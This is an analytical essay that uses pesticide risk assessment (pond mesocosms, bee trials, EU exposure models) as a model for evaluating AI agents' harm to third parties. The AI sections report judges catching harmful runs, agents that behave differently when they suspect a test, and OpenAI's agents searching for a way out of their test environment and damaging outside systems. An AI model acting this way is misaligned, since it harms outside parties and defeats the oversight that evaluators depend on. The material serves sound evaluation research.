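Across three test environments, two judges, an inspector and a log reader, both gave a verdict on 127 harmful runs. Both caught 66, the inspector alone caught 33, the log reader alone caught 10, and both missed 18. The log reader did better when an agent had gone along with a harmful instruction but changed nothing. In one case, the inspector could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

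When a run was counted as harmful if either judge objected, the two judges together caught 86% of the harms, compared with 78% for the inspector alone and 60% for the log reader alone. In one environment, they also raised false alarms on 15 of 86 harmless runs, while the log reader alone raised 6. A single judge given both kinds of evidence did no better, because it made only about half as many tool calls once it had the log.

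An evaluator testing a new agent would not know about the 18 missed cases, and might try to estimate them. Ecologists have a method for this. They trap animals twice and use the overlap between the catches to estimate how many they never caught. If the two judges missed harms independently, the expected number missed by both would be

33 × 10 / 66 = 5

The actual number was more than three times as high, presumably because harms that are hard for one judge to see are often hard for the other to see too. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that they have found nearly all the harms.

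The study shows that a judge can find unlisted routes to a listed harm. On four tasks that left the agent free to choose its target, the inspector found the harm every time, while the check written in advance found it once. The study doesn't show whether a judge would notice a kind of harm that nobody had listed. The researchers supplied the list of types, and the 127 cases are all harms that people or the researchers' own checks had already identified, so they can't be used to calculate what share of unforeseen harms the judge would catch. The judge can also inspect only the systems its tools reach, so one confined to OpenAI's test environment would not have seen the damage at Hugging Face.

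### A sensitivity distribution for third parties

For most harms, it would be meaningless to test an agent on eight kinds of third party, fit a curve to the results and announce a level that protects 95% of the rest. A patient, a shareholder and a wiki moderator suffer different things, and there is no common dose. The evaluator also chooses how to divide third parties into kinds, so splitting patients into five kinds would change the curve even if the agent's effects stayed the same.

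The method could work for burdens that do have a dose. Suppose researchers draw open-source projects at random from a public register and find out how many machine-written bug reports each can handle in a week before its backlog starts to grow. The dose is reports per week, the endpoint is the same for every project, and the register defines the population. If the median project can handle 20 reports and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5, the level that overloads 5% of projects is

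20 × 10^(−1.645 × 0.5) ≈ 3 reports a week

These figures are invented, but researchers could collect real ones. They would have to include projects run by one person in their spare time, which are probably the easiest to overload and the least likely to answer a survey. An assessment factor could allow for weeks when volunteers are on holiday.

Even there, the 5% would be a choice about whom to leave unprotected. When the harm is a leaked medical record or an emptied bank account, an evaluator should not leave out the most vulnerable 5% of people. It would make more sense to look for the people whom the agent harms most often or most severely and test those cases directly.

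## Artificial ponds, tents and field trials

A species sensitivity distribution combines results from species tested separately, so it can't show what happens when one species eats another or competes with it for food. Companies and researchers study these interactions in mesocosms, which are outdoor test systems, such as artificial ponds, that hold a whole community of species. A company usually pays for such a higher-tier study only after its product has failed the first tier.

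Competition between species can greatly change a test result. Liess and colleagues (2013), in *Cumulative effects of thiacloprid on non-target invertebrates*, exposed mosquito populations to repeated low doses of thiacloprid, a neonicotinoid, over several generations. Mosquitoes that shared the water with water fleas, which tolerate the insecticide better, kept declining and did not recover. Without the water fleas, harming the mosquitoes took about ten times as much thiacloprid, and they recovered faster. That difference alone would take up the whole safety margin provided by the EU's first-tier assessment factor of 10 for long-term results.

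### How a pond study works

Brock, Hammers-Wirtz and colleagues (2014), in *The minimum detectable difference (MDD) and the interpretation of treatment-related effects*, describe the usual design. Testers fill a set of tanks or ponds and stock them with sediment, algae, plants and small animals, or wait for animals to colonise them. They may mix water between the ponds so that all start out as alike as possible. Some ponds stay untreated as controls. The others receive the pesticide, preferably at five or more concentrations, with at least two ponds for each. Most studies have fewer than 30 ponds, and many have fewer than 20.

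For weeks or months afterwards, testers measure the pesticide in the water and count what lives there, for example with nets for plankton and traps for insects that emerge at the surface. They compare each population with the controls on each date. With 24 species and eight dates, there are 192 comparisons, and about ten will look significant by chance. Assessors therefore give little weight to a single odd result and more to a decline that lasts over consecutive dates and grows with the concentration. They also analyse the community as a whole, using methods such as principal response curves, which plot how far the mix of species in the treated ponds differs from that in the controls over time.

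In an example from Brock and colleagues, testers applied an insecticide on days 0 and 14 and counted phantom midges, a kind of small fly.

| Concentration (µg per litre) | Significant decline in midges | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | No effect |
| 0.8 | Day 21 only | Slight effect |
| 1.6 | Days 21 to 35 | Clear effect, recovery within eight weeks |
| 3.3 | Days 21 to 49 | Clear effect, recovery within eight weeks |

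If midges were the most sensitive animals in the ponds, an assessor using the threshold option would start from 0.8 µg per litre, because that option can still accept a slight, brief effect. An assessor using the recovery option could start from 3.3 µg. Either would then divide by an assessment factor, which is typically 2 to 4 at this tier, compared with 10 to 100 in the first tier (Duquesne, Alalouni and colleagues, 2020, *Better define beta*). With a factor of 3, the regulatory acceptable concentration would be about 0.27 µg per litre under the threshold option and 1.1 µg under the recovery option, a fourfold difference based on the same pond data.

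### Harm that passes through the food web

In *An Unforeseen Chain of Events*, Relyea and Diecks (2008) put tadpoles of two frog species in 300-gallon outdoor tanks and added malathion, a common insecticide. Some tanks received one moderate dose and others a low dose every week. None of the doses was high enough to kill tadpoles directly (University of Pittsburgh press release, *Pitt Research Shows That Low Concentrations of Common Insecticide Can Decimate Tadpole Populations*). But malathion killed the zooplankton, tiny animals that eat floating algae. The floating algae multiplied and kept light from reaching the algae at the bottom, which tadpoles eat. Wood frogs mature quickly and mostly escaped the shortage. Leopard frogs take longer, and 43% of those in the tanks dosed weekly did not mature.

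The single dose was 25 times as concentrated as all the weekly doses combined, yet it did less harm because the zooplankton had time to recover. The first-tier assumption that a smaller dose is safer was correct for malathion's direct effect on each tadpole, but not for its effect on the pond as a whole.

It is also hard to predict which species will gain and which will lose. Dragonfly nymphs eat tadpoles, and when researchers killed the nymphs with another insecticide, endosulfan, the number of tadpoles rose (*Indirect Effect of Pesticides on Insects and Other Arthropods*).

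*Agrochemicals increase risk of human schistosomiasis* (Halstead, Hoover and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on how agrochemicals might harm people. Schistosomiasis is caused by parasitic worms that develop in freshwater snails and then enter people through the skin. The researchers stocked 60 tanks in Florida with three species of snail and with crayfish and giant water bugs, which eat snails. They randomly assigned five tanks to each of 12 treatments, which included fertilizer, the weedkiller atrazine and the insecticide chlorpyrifos, alone and in combination. They added worm eggs on three dates.

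Chlorpyrifos killed the snails' predators, so the snails multiplied, and tanks with more snails had more infected ones. Atrazine and fertilizer also increased the number of snails, by helping the algae they eat. The researchers also tested the chemicals directly on the worms' eggs and larvae and found no effect that mattered for infection, so laboratory tests like these would not have linked chlorpyrifos to the disease.

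The researchers then used a model, fitted partly to data from a village in Senegal, to estimate how many mated female worms each one would produce. The disease dies out if this number stays below 1. It was below 1 with predators and 3.6 without them, and chlorpyrifos raised it up to tenfold compared with the controls. These estimates are less certain than the snail counts. The 95% interval around 3.6 runs from 1.3 to 6.1, only 15 tanks still held infected snails of the species the researchers analysed, and the tanks gave snails few places to hide, which may have exaggerated the importance of predators. But a later review, *Effects of agrochemical pollution on schistosomiasis transmission*, also concludes that the indirect effects outweigh the direct ones. The direct effects on snails and worms would by themselves reduce transmission, so tests of those animals alone would wrongly indicate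 a decrease.

In *Networks in Aquatic Communities Collapse Upon Neonicotinoid‐Induced Stress*, Barmentlo, Schrama and colleagues (2025) tested thiacloprid on a whole community. They let animals from a lake colonise 36 ditches for five months, closed the ditches off, and added thiacloprid twice at 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 µg per litre, with nine ditches per concentration. A month later, the number of species had not changed significantly, but the total number of animals had fallen by 18% at the lowest concentration and by 36% at the other two. At 1 µg per litre, the invertebrates ate 80% less dead plant matter than in the controls, and floating algae had more than quadrupled.

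The measured thiacloprid concentration in those ditches was 0.85 µg per litre just after treatment, below EPA's benchmark of 0.97 µg per litre for long-term exposure of freshwater invertebrates. Half the thiacloprid disappeared within four days. An assessor who only counted species would have seen no problem, even though most of the decomposition had stopped.

Barmentlo and colleagues also argue that 0.1 µg is harmful, because the number of strong correlations between the population sizes of different species fell from 23 in the controls to 14. This evidence is weaker because each correlation rests on nine ditches, two species can rise and fall together without affecting each other, and the ditches treated at that concentration functioned about as well as the controls.

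### How large a loss a study can overlook

Two ponds with the same treatment can hold very different numbers of midges, because weather and chance affect each one differently. With only a few ponds, a real loss may be impossible to tell from this variation. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap between treated and control ponds that would count as statistically significant:

MDD = t × s × √(1/n₀ + 1/n)

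Here n₀ is the number of control ponds, n is the number of ponds at one concentration, s is the standard deviation among ponds with the same treatment, and t comes from a statistical table. Analysts normally use logarithms of the counts.

Suppose a study has three control ponds and two treated ponds at each of five concentrations, and s is 0.5 in natural logarithms, so similar ponds typically differ from their average by a factor of about 1.6. Then t is 1.895, ignoring a small correction for multiple comparisons. The minimum detectable difference is 1.895 × 0.5 × √(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.865, or a loss of 1 − e^(−0.865) = 58%.

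Duquesne and colleagues, who work for the German Environment Agency, note that a study would detect a loss of exactly this size only half the time. They want an 80% chance of detection, the usual standard for laboratory tests. This requires adding a second value from the table to t. In the example, t becomes 1.895 + 0.896 and the detectable loss rises to 72%. Doubling the number of ponds in every group, to 26 in all, would lower it to 57%. For a real study with three control ponds and two per concentration, they calculated that the detectable loss of midges on day 21 was 77% with a 50% chance of detection and 89% with an 80% chance.

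EFSA puts a population in its best class if the study can detect a loss of less than 50%, which it describes as being able to detect small effects. Yet a 40% loss is medium under the definitions that EFSA's experts use for protection goals. Brock and colleagues would require adequate data on at least eight potentially sensitive populations, but a population qualifies if its minimum detectable difference is below 100% on five dates. On each of those dates, the study could therefore have a poor chance of detecting a 90% loss.

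Levine and colleagues, who are industry scientists, also write that mesocosm studies can have too few replicates and low statistical power. Testing a series of concentrations partly compensates for this. If harm rises steeply, a 60% loss that goes unnoticed at one concentration may be a 95% loss at the next, which testers will notice. The acceptable concentration is then too high by about one step. An assessment factor of 3 can cover one step if each concentration is double the last, but it can't cover several steps or a harm that increases slowly.

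Sampling each pond more heavily can do more than adding ponds to help a trial detect smaller effects. Brock and colleagues estimate that going from two to four ponds per concentration lowers the minimum detectable difference by at most 11%, while doubling the number of traps or the volume of water sampled can lower it by 5–25% or more.

### Species that never enter the pond

More traps won't help if the most vulnerable species are absent. Stoneflies, for instance, live in running water, so a still pond has none. Testers also can't know beforehand which animals will settle in their ponds in useful numbers. *Long-term stream invertebrate community alterations induced by the insecticide thiacloprid* reports that most communities in earlier experiments contained few sensitive, long-lived species, and that long experiments are exceptionally rare. In one long experiment, brief exposure to 0.1 µg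 of thiacloprid per litre strongly affected sensitive, long-lived insects. That was the lowest harmful concentration that the review *Effects of neonicotinoids and fipronil on non-target invertebrates* had found for any community.

An insect that breeds once a year cannot replace its losses within the eight weeks that the recovery option allows. Midges can, but they may return sooner to a test pond surrounded by healthy ponds than to a farm where every ditch has received the same spray. A test can also underestimate recovery, because freshwater shrimps readily recolonise a stream from upstream but cannot get into an isolated tank.

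Even when a population clearly declines, researchers can't tell why from the pond study alone. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment* explains that tadpoles in such a study may have died from poison, predators, hunger, disease or a combination of these. Halstead and colleagues could separate the causes because they also tested the chemicals directly on the worms.

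### Bees in tents and worms in fields

Outdoor bee studies come in two main forms. In a semi-field study, testers put a small colony in a tent over a flowering crop, so the bees have to feed on it. In a field trial, the hives stand beside a treated field and the bees fly where they like.

The tent guarantees exposure, but confinement is hard on bees that normally forage over long distances. If the control colonies also shrink, the pesticide's effect is harder to see, and testers have to stop before the colonies run out of food. The result also depends on what is planted. Schäfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which neonicotinoids reduced the development of wild bees by 69% in enclosures planted only with oilseed rape, while a varied mix of wild plants offset the effect. Both kinds of planting occur on real farms, so a company could get a reassuring or an alarming result from the same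 chemical by choosing what to sow.

The main difficulty in a field trial is that bees dilute their dose by foraging outside the treated field. A colony that forages up to 1.5 km from its hive covers about 700 hectares, of which a two-hectare trial field is 0.3%. Bees prefer a rich crop in flower, so they will collect much more than 0.3% of their food there. But if they collect 20%, they receive only a fifth of the dose they would get if the crop were their only food, as it might be in a region full of oilseed rape.

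Bees from control hives within flying distance of the treated field can bring the pesticide back, and neighbouring farmers may be using it too. Either makes the control and treated colonies more alike and hides an effect. Testers can move the control hives farther away, but those colonies then have different flowers, soil and weather.

Six hives beside one field share that field's weather and flowers, so statistically they are closer to one replicate than to six. If average colony size varies by 15% from field to field, testers would need about seven treated and seven untreated fields for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% loss. They would need about 28 of each for the same chance of detecting a 10% loss, the limit that EU ministers backed in 2021. Schäfer and colleagues argue that one field study may have found no effect on pollinators because of its statistical design, and say that the defenders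 of EU regulation who cited the study acknowledge this.

Soil trials have a similar mismatch between goal and method. EFSA's 2017 *Scientific Opinion addressing the state of the science on risk assessment* for soil organisms would allow earthworm numbers in a field to fall by 10–35% for some months, but the standard field trial cannot reliably detect a fall of less than 50%. Newer trials can detect a fall of 30–40% in total earthworm numbers, but they are less sensitive for single species because there are fewer worms to count. Ernst, Amorim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Intermediate-tier options in the environmental risk assessment of plant protection products* that the current scheme accepts early losses if the worms recover within a year. They would like to add a step between the laboratory and the field, such as tests on small communities assembled in containers of soil, but few people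 have experience with such tests.

### Simulated surroundings for agents

*HAICOSYSTEM*, a 2024 test environment with simulated users, is an early equivalent of a mesocosm for AI agents. It contains 132 scenarios in fields such as health care and finance. In each one, an agent talks with a user over several turns and may have tools, such as a patient database. The language model GPT-4o simulates the user, generates the tools' outputs and is also used to assess whether the agent behaved safely. When the researchers checked 100 episodes by hand, they found the user believable in 92% and the tools free of critical errors in 94%.

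As in the ponds, interaction exposed problems that simpler tests missed. In scenarios adapted from an older collection of malicious requests, GPT-4-turbo behaved unsafely up to three times as often in a conversation as when it received a single message. Scenarios from a newer collection showed no increase. The researchers suspect that the model's developer had trained it on the older requests, so it recognised them in their original form. Well-meaning users sometimes made agents safer by supplying information the agents lacked.

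The 12 models in the main comparison behaved unsafely in 49–71% of episodes. These rates are weak evidence about everyday use because the designers chose risky situations and included many malicious users.

Some scenarios do count harm to outsiders. In one, smoke comes from a kitchen, and the checklist of bad outcomes includes calling the fire department when there is no fire. But the main score is yes or no, so an agent that summons one fire engine for nothing gets the same score as an agent that summons ten. The researchers also tried graded scores, which showed the same trend, but these are a judge's ratings and don't measure how much time firefighters lose.

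Each episode also has only one agent, so the kind of harm that reached the leopard frogs can't occur. Suppose evaluators simulate a volunteer software project and let 1,000 agents look for bugs in it. Each agent files one plausible report. The volunteers fall behind, a warning about a serious flaw waits for a month, and criminals use the flaw against people who have never heard of the agents. Because each report is acceptable on its own, evaluators would have to track the backlog and the losses of the software's users, as well as the agents' actions, to detect the harm.

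Unlike a pond, such a simulation would let evaluators run the same project twice from an identical starting point, once with the agents and once without. The results would still vary somewhat, because simulated people don't answer the same way every time, but evaluators could repeat both versions cheaply.

Evaluators would have to count their replicates as carefully as bee researchers do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages, so the attack is closer to one group's failure than to 700 independent failures. If evaluators run 20 separate simulations with 1,000 agents in each and see no harm, they can be 95% confident only that harm occurs in less than 14% of such simulations. Treating the 20,000 agents as independent would wrongly suggest that fewer than 1 in 6,000 agents causes harm.

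### Agents that suspect a test

Midges behave the same way whether or not somebody is counting them, but an AI agent may work out that it is in a test. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had voiced suspicion of being tested.

If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, tests will understate the harm it causes. Suppose an agent harms a third party in 1 of every 1,000 runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, evaluators will measure a rate of 1 in 10,000. If it always suspects a test, they will measure zero, however many runs they do. Bees also behave differently in a tent, but they don't adjust their behaviour to suit the experimenter.

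An agent that suspects it is being tested can also be more reckless, because it may do damage it would avoid in ordinary work if it believes nothing is at stake. This may have happened when Anthropic's models discounted evidence that their targets were real. Evaluators can't correct for suspicion with an assessment factor, since they don't know whether the true rate of damage is higher or lower than the measured one.

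Evaluators could compare the test runs in which the agent voices suspicion with those in which it doesn't. But the most artificial scenarios probably arouse the most suspicion, so the two groups would differ in other ways, and an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it. Evaluators would do better to copy real tasks closely enough that the agent voices suspicion no more often in tests than in ordinary use. This is difficult for rare and serious harms, because the tempting situations that bring them out also look like tests.

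### Keeping the test closed

Halstead and colleagues were breeding disease-carrying snails outdoors in Florida, so they planned for escapes. They used tanks with inward-projecting rims, filled them only halfway and covered them with weighted cloth. They put two fences around the site, with snail poison between them, and a chain-link and barbed-wire fence enclosed the facility. The nearest natural water was at least 200 metres away. Before emptying the tanks, they killed everything inside with swimming-pool chlorine. The researchers also gave blood samples before the experiment and several months after it, to check whether the worms carried by the snails had infected anyone.

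A snail that got past the rim would still have had to cross the poison. Unlike snails, OpenAI's agents searched for a way out. A test environment for agents therefore needs more independent barriers than a pond does, and evaluators should expect the agent to try each one.

HAICOSYSTEM largely avoids the problem because a language model generates the tools' replies, so an agent can send an email or prescribe a drug without anything leaving the simulation. But a simulated computer system has only the weaknesses that the language model writes into it, so the test can't show what an agent would do with a real flaw that nobody knew about. To see that, evaluators need to run real software on machines that aren't connected to anyone else's.

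They would also need something like the blood tests. After each test, they could search the records for any contact with an outside system and warn that system's owner at once, which OpenAI did not do for Services Australia.

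## Predicting exposure and checking it against measurements

Pond studies estimate the concentration of a pesticide that a community of species can withstand. Regulators also need to know, before farmers start using the product, whether real ditches and streams will stay below that concentration. EU assessors use computer models to predict this. Researchers have compared the predictions with water and soil samples, but they disagree sharply about what the comparison means.

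### How the EU models work

The models come from FOCUS, a forum that the European Commission and industry jointly founded. FOCUS (2015) describes four steps for surface water. Step 1 assumes that a whole year's pesticide enters the water at once. Step 2 spreads it over several applications and lets some of it break down in between. Step 3 simulates ten standard landscapes, each with its own soil, slope, weather and crops, and a pond, ditch or stream beside the field. Step 4 adds local details or protective measures. If a product passes one step, the next isn't required.

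At step 3, assessors enter the crop, the application rate, the season, how firmly the chemical binds to soil and how quickly it breaks down. In the simplest case, breakdown follows a half-life:

share left after t days = 0.5^(t / half-life)

If the half-life is 30 days and heavy rain comes 60 days after spraying, a quarter of the pesticide remains to wash off. If the half-life is actually 60 days, half remains. The models estimate how much pesticide leaves the field through drains or over the surface, add the spray that drifts on the wind, and calculate the concentration in the water over time.

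The standard ditch is 100 metres long and 1 metre wide, with at least 30 cm of water, so it holds 30,000 litres. Suppose a farmer sprays 1 kg per hectare, or 100 milligrams per square metre, and 1% of that rate drifts onto the ditch. The ditch then receives 100 milligrams, which makes 3.3 µg per litre. If the regulatory acceptable concentration is 1 µg per litre, the product fails. Now suppose an unsprayed strip along the ditch cuts the drift to 0.2%. The prediction falls to 0.67 µg and the product passes, although it is exactly as poisonous as before. (The drift percentages and the limit are invented.)

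Assessors therefore account for a condition of use by lowering the exposure estimate, and the result is only as accurate as the reduction they assume. The United States has a points system for such measures, which Brain, in *Tiered Risk Assessment, Best Available Data, And Why It Matters To Agriculture*, calls "somewhat crude and generic". Brain, who works for Syngenta, worries that farmers will have to do too much. But a crude value can also lead to farmers doing too little, because a strip that works on flat land may do little on a slope.

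### What a realistic worst case covers

FOCUS describes the ten landscapes as a "realistic worst case". Together they are meant to give predictions that at least 90% of real situations in the EU will not exceed, so some are expected to exceed them.

Many of the assumptions are moderate. The drainage landscapes use a year of average rainfall. For the runoff landscapes, a program that picks spraying dates looks for nearly dry days followed by at least 10 mm of rain within ten days. This represents a careful farmer reasonably well, but a farmer who sprays just before a storm may cause a higher concentration than the model predicts.

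For EU approval of an active substance, a safe result in one of the ten landscapes is enough, provided that every type of water body in that landscape passes. Countries can then examine their own conditions before they authorise a product. The guidance's 2003 foreword also recommends using the models "as if they were validated" while further checks continue, and researchers have since done many of those checks.

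### Why 73% and 13% can both be true

Schäfer, Filser and colleagues (2025), in *How pesticide exposure and effects match with the intention of European pesticide regulation*, collected 23 cases from 11 studies, most of which compared measured concentrations with a model's prediction or a regulatory limit. They estimated that on average 73% of sites exceeded the prediction or limit, but only 13% of detected concentrations did. The results ranged from 25% to 100% of sites and from 5% to 45% of concentrations.

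The two averages are compatible because one high reading is enough to put a site in the first group. If each detected concentration has a 13% chance of being too high, independently of the others, the share of sites with at least one exceedance after n detections is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

With ten detections per site, the formula gives 75%. A laboratory can easily reach ten by testing a few samples for dozens of pesticides. Real exceedances cluster at particular places and times, so the formula shows only that the figures are compatible.

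The share of sites is probably closer to what matters for a stream insect, since a single pulse can kill it. But that share grows with the number of samples, so it is a poor measure of the models' accuracy. With ten detections per site, a model that met its 90% target exactly would leave 65% of sites with at least one exceedance. The share of concentrations is easier to compare with the target, and 13% is only slightly worse than the 10% that the target allows. It would be lower if it included the samples in which laboratories found nothing.

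The average also mixes predictions with limits. If a model predicts 0.1 µg per litre and the limit is 1 µg, a reading of 0.3 µg shows that the prediction was too low, but it is still below the limit. The review is therefore good evidence that pesticides often exceed some benchmark somewhere, but weaker evidence that the models are badly wrong.

### Pesticides in German streams

The most detailed check comes from Germany, where Liess and colleagues sampled small streams at 124 places between April and July in 2018 and 2019. They sampled every three weeks and took extra samples whenever the water rose by at least 5 cm, because rain washes pesticides off fields. They concluded that pesticides were the dominant influence on vulnerable stream insects.

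The result of such a survey depends on which substances the researchers look for and how they judge risk. According to the 2026 article by Schäfer and colleagues, Weisner and colleagues found 39 pesticides above their acceptable concentrations in German streams, at 81% of sites. When they chose substances and judged risks as EU water law requires, they found 11 above the limits, at 35% of sites.

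*Confronting pesticide exposure predictions from different models to observations from a monitoring study* (Scharlach, Boström and colleagues, 2026) used the samples taken after rain to test the models on 36 pesticides. For each pesticide, it compared the average prediction with the 90th percentile of the measured values and with the highest measured value. The second column converts the average error from a logarithmic scale into a ratio.

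| Model | Typical prediction, compared with the 90th percentile | Pesticides predicted too low at the 90th percentile | Pesticides predicted too low at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | about 330 times higher | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | about 60 times higher | 0 | 4 |
| Step 3 | about 26 times higher | 1 | 7 |

The models usually overestimated exposure, which supports their defenders, but the more realistic models also missed more of the peaks. Step 3 also distinguished poorly between pesticides. The correlation between its predictions and the 90th percentiles was 0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

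A much simpler model, a single equation, shows how realism can remove a safety margin. It normally assumes that farmers treat 20% of the land draining into a stream. When Scharlach and colleagues replaced this with 4.4%, the average they calculated from crop maps near the German streams, the predictions came closer to the measurements. But the number of pesticides whose maximum concentration the model underestimated rose from 13 to 32 out of 59, because the unrealistic 20% had been making up for whatever else the model left out.

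The comparison is limited because the researchers had no records of what farmers near the streams had sprayed. They instead used average German application rates and assumed a single application. They also left out concentrations too low to measure reliably, and including them made the models' predictions look more cautious.

### The industry's defence and the reply

Schriever, Jene and colleagues (2025) argue in *The European regulatory system for plant protection products* that the system protects the environment well. They work for BASF, Syngenta, Bayer and a German trade association. Schäfer and colleagues replied in a 2026 article.

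The industry scientists point out that, of the 20 pesticides that most often exceeded their limits in the German streams, 15 did so in fewer than 6% of samples. Thiacloprid exceeded its limit most often, in 34.4% of samples. But many samples can contain an exceedance even if each pesticide rarely exceeds its limit. If each of 20 pesticides independently exceeded its limit in 3% of samples, 46% of samples would contain at least one exceedance.

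They also cite a study that sampled water daily for years at three locations and found exceedances on fewer than 3% of days. Schäfer and colleagues reply that most of those days fell outside the spraying season, when the water often contained too little pesticide to detect. Three percent of a year is about 11 days, which could be most of the days that matter if they all come just after spraying.

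Some of the disagreement is about which limit to use. For six of the pesticides, the stream researchers used lower limits than the ones in force when regulators authorised the products. Only clothianidin, fipronil and methiocarb exceeded their original limits in more than 6% of samples. The defence of the lower limits is that regulators revise limits as they learn more, and that Weisner and colleagues used up-to-date values from the German authority. The original limits are the right ones for judging whether the exposure models predicted exposure correctly, while the new ones are better for judging whether the insects are safe. If a limit has fallen because of new toxicity data, the original assessment underestimated the effects, even if its exposure prediction was correct.

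Schriever and colleagues attribute many high concentrations to sources the models don't cover, such as sewage works, farmyards where people rinse sprayers, and accidental spills. Another team examined 44 of the German sites and found signs of wastewater at 32. The industry scientists also mention photographs of sloping fields that run up to the stream without a planted strip, though the photographs don't show whether any product's label required one.

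The reply grants that such sources lie outside the assessment, but it points out that only a minority of pesticides have substantial uses outside farming and argues that regulators have to deal with the total amount in the water. That seems right if the aim is to protect streams. Rinsing a sprayer is a predictable part of using a pesticide, and an assessment that leaves it out can be accurate about losses from the field but still wrong about the concentration in a nearby ditch. However, a better runoff model would not address pesticide washed off a dirty farmyard.

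The two sides also disagree about how much pesticides contribute to the loss of wildlife. The industry scientists say changes in land use are the main cause, and describe a stream in a German nature reserve where insect numbers fell by more than 80% over 42 years without pesticides. Schäfer and colleagues accept that there are many causes and that the share due to pesticides is unknown, but note that only 27 of the 741 cases in one synthesis the industry side relies on considered pesticides. That is too few to conclude that pesticides matter little, even if the synthesis can show that land use matters a great deal.

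The German data show that some pesticides exceeded even their original limits, but the cause is unclear from them, because nobody can fairly compare a model's predictions with measurements from a stream without knowing what farmers sprayed nearby, when and how. Farmers already keep such records, and a group of researchers wants the EU to link them to monitoring programmes, according to a press release from idw.

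### Mixtures and repeated spraying

Farmers rarely treat a field just once with a single product. Schriever and colleagues say that assessors consider the combined effect of the active substances within a single product, but acknowledge that the assessment does not cover spray series (the different products a farmer applies one after another) or combined use across a landscape.

A simple way to include mixtures is to add up how much of its limit each substance uses:

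combined quotient = Σ (concentration / acceptable concentration)

Ten pesticides, each at 30% of its own limit, have a combined quotient of 3, so the mixture fails even though each pesticide passes. Adding the quotients assumes that the substances act in the same way. It can overstate the danger if they harm different species, and understate it if one makes another more toxic. There is some evidence that ignoring mixtures matters. Schäfer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) which found that mixtures of products at recommended rates harmed soil animals more than single pesticides did.

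Repeated use of the same pesticide can also build up a residue. If a farmer applies one dose a year and a share r remains when the next dose arrives, the amount just after spraying eventually approaches

dose / (1 − r)

With a half-life of 180 days, r is about 0.25 and the residue peaks at 1.3 doses; with 360 days, it peaks at 2 doses. Only two studies in the review by Schäfer and colleagues checked breakdown rates, and they found that 65% and 90% of residues, respectively, disappeared more slowly than regulators had assumed. The industry scientists explain that many pesticides break down quickly at first and slowly later, so a half-life from the fast phase understates what remains. This may explain some of the gap, but it doesn't reduce an earthworm's exposure to the residue in the field.

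Neighbours also add to the exposure. The model of the standard ditch assumes that two hectares upstream are untreated, so water from them dilutes the pesticide in the treated field's drainage water about threefold. If everyone along the ditch grows the same crop and sprays in the same week, most of that dilution disappears.

Approving each pesticide separately does not limit the total toxicity applied. *Increasing applied pesticide toxicity trends counteract the global reduction target to safeguard biodiversity* (Wolfram, 2026) examined more than 600 pesticides worldwide and found that total applied toxicity, which combines the amounts used with how poisonous they are, had risen for most of eight groups of species. About 20 pesticides accounted for most of this toxicity. *A Regional Budget System for Pesticide Management Systems-First Environmental Risk Assessment* (Topping, Axelman and Williams,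 2026) proposes giving each region of the EU an annual toxicity budget and each pesticide a value in the same units. A new product would then have to share the budget with those already in use.

### Estimating third parties' exposure to agents

Evaluators of AI agents could start with a similar calculation:

expected harmful runs = number of runs × share of runs that can affect a third party × chance of harm in such a run

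Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs, all of which bring it into contact with a third party, and harms nobody. By the rule of three, the 3/n formula used earlier, testers can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about 1%. If the developer expects a million runs a day and doesn't know how many will involve third parties, it has to allow for as many as 10,000 harmful runs a day, although the test results are also consistent with zero.

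Suppose the developer now searches its logs and finds that only 5% of runs can affect a third party. The upper limit falls to 500 a day. To get the same reduction by testing alone, it would need 6,000 clean runs instead of 300. Good exposure data can therefore replace a lot of testing, but any error in the 5% figure causes a proportional error in the upper limit.

The share of runs that can affect someone depends largely on permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. This division is useful for counting exposure. An agent that can only read a mailbox puts at risk the people whose messages are in it. If it can also send email, it can reach anyone with an email address.

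The calculation would include limits on use, as it does for pesticides, and evaluators should credit those limits only with the reduction that has been measured. The confirmation policy described earlier reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71% in an office benchmark. Applying the lower figure would reduce the 500 to 240. Evaluators would wrongly arrive at zero if they assumed the policy gave complete protection.

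Covering 90% of situations would also be too weak a target for AI agents. When a pesticide exceeds its predicted concentration in the worst tenth of ditches, the excess is often moderate, and levels in the other ditches give some warning of it. But an agent might behave perfectly in 99.9% of runs and break into a company's systems in the rest.

### Many agents, one third party

AI agents can produce a gap closely resembling the one between 73% of sites and 13% of concentrations. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 runs that involve a certain kind of website. The developer can truthfully report that 99.9% of those runs were harmless. But a site that receives 1,000 such runs a year has a 63% chance of at least one harmful run that year, and the site's owner needs this second figure.

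The effects of agents from different developers can also combine, like those of different pesticides in a ditch. For example, a volunteer software project might be able to handle ten machine-written bug reports a week. If five developers each limit their own agents to four, every developer stays within the project's capacity, but the project could receive 20 reports. A budget like the one that Topping and colleagues propose would set the total first and divide it among the developers. Somebody would have to count reports across all five developers, so the agents would have to identify themselves.

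To estimate exposure properly, evaluators would need to know how many runs use each set of permissions, how many of them contact people or systems outside the user's own, and how many go ahead without a person's confirmation. They would also need to know how unevenly those contacts are spread, because a few websites could receive thousands of contacts even if the average is one per site.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published breakdowns of what people use their chatbots for. These can help evaluators choose realistic test tasks, but a category such as scheduling doesn't show whether the agent wrote to nobody or to 50 people. A developer could publish how many people its agent wrote to without revealing what any user asked for.

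The researchers who sampled the German streams had to work without spraying records, whereas a developer that logs its agents' actions has the equivalent of a record for every field. But the log covers only the agent's own actions, so it would include a message the agent sent to a stranger but not the three hours the stranger spent dealing with it.

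## How neonicotinoids passed the tests and what they did to bees

The EU's models for streams are rough, but they at least assume that some pesticide will reach the water. When France considered an insecticidal coating for sunflower seeds in 1993, its expert commission accepted the manufacturer's claim that none of the insecticide would reach bees.

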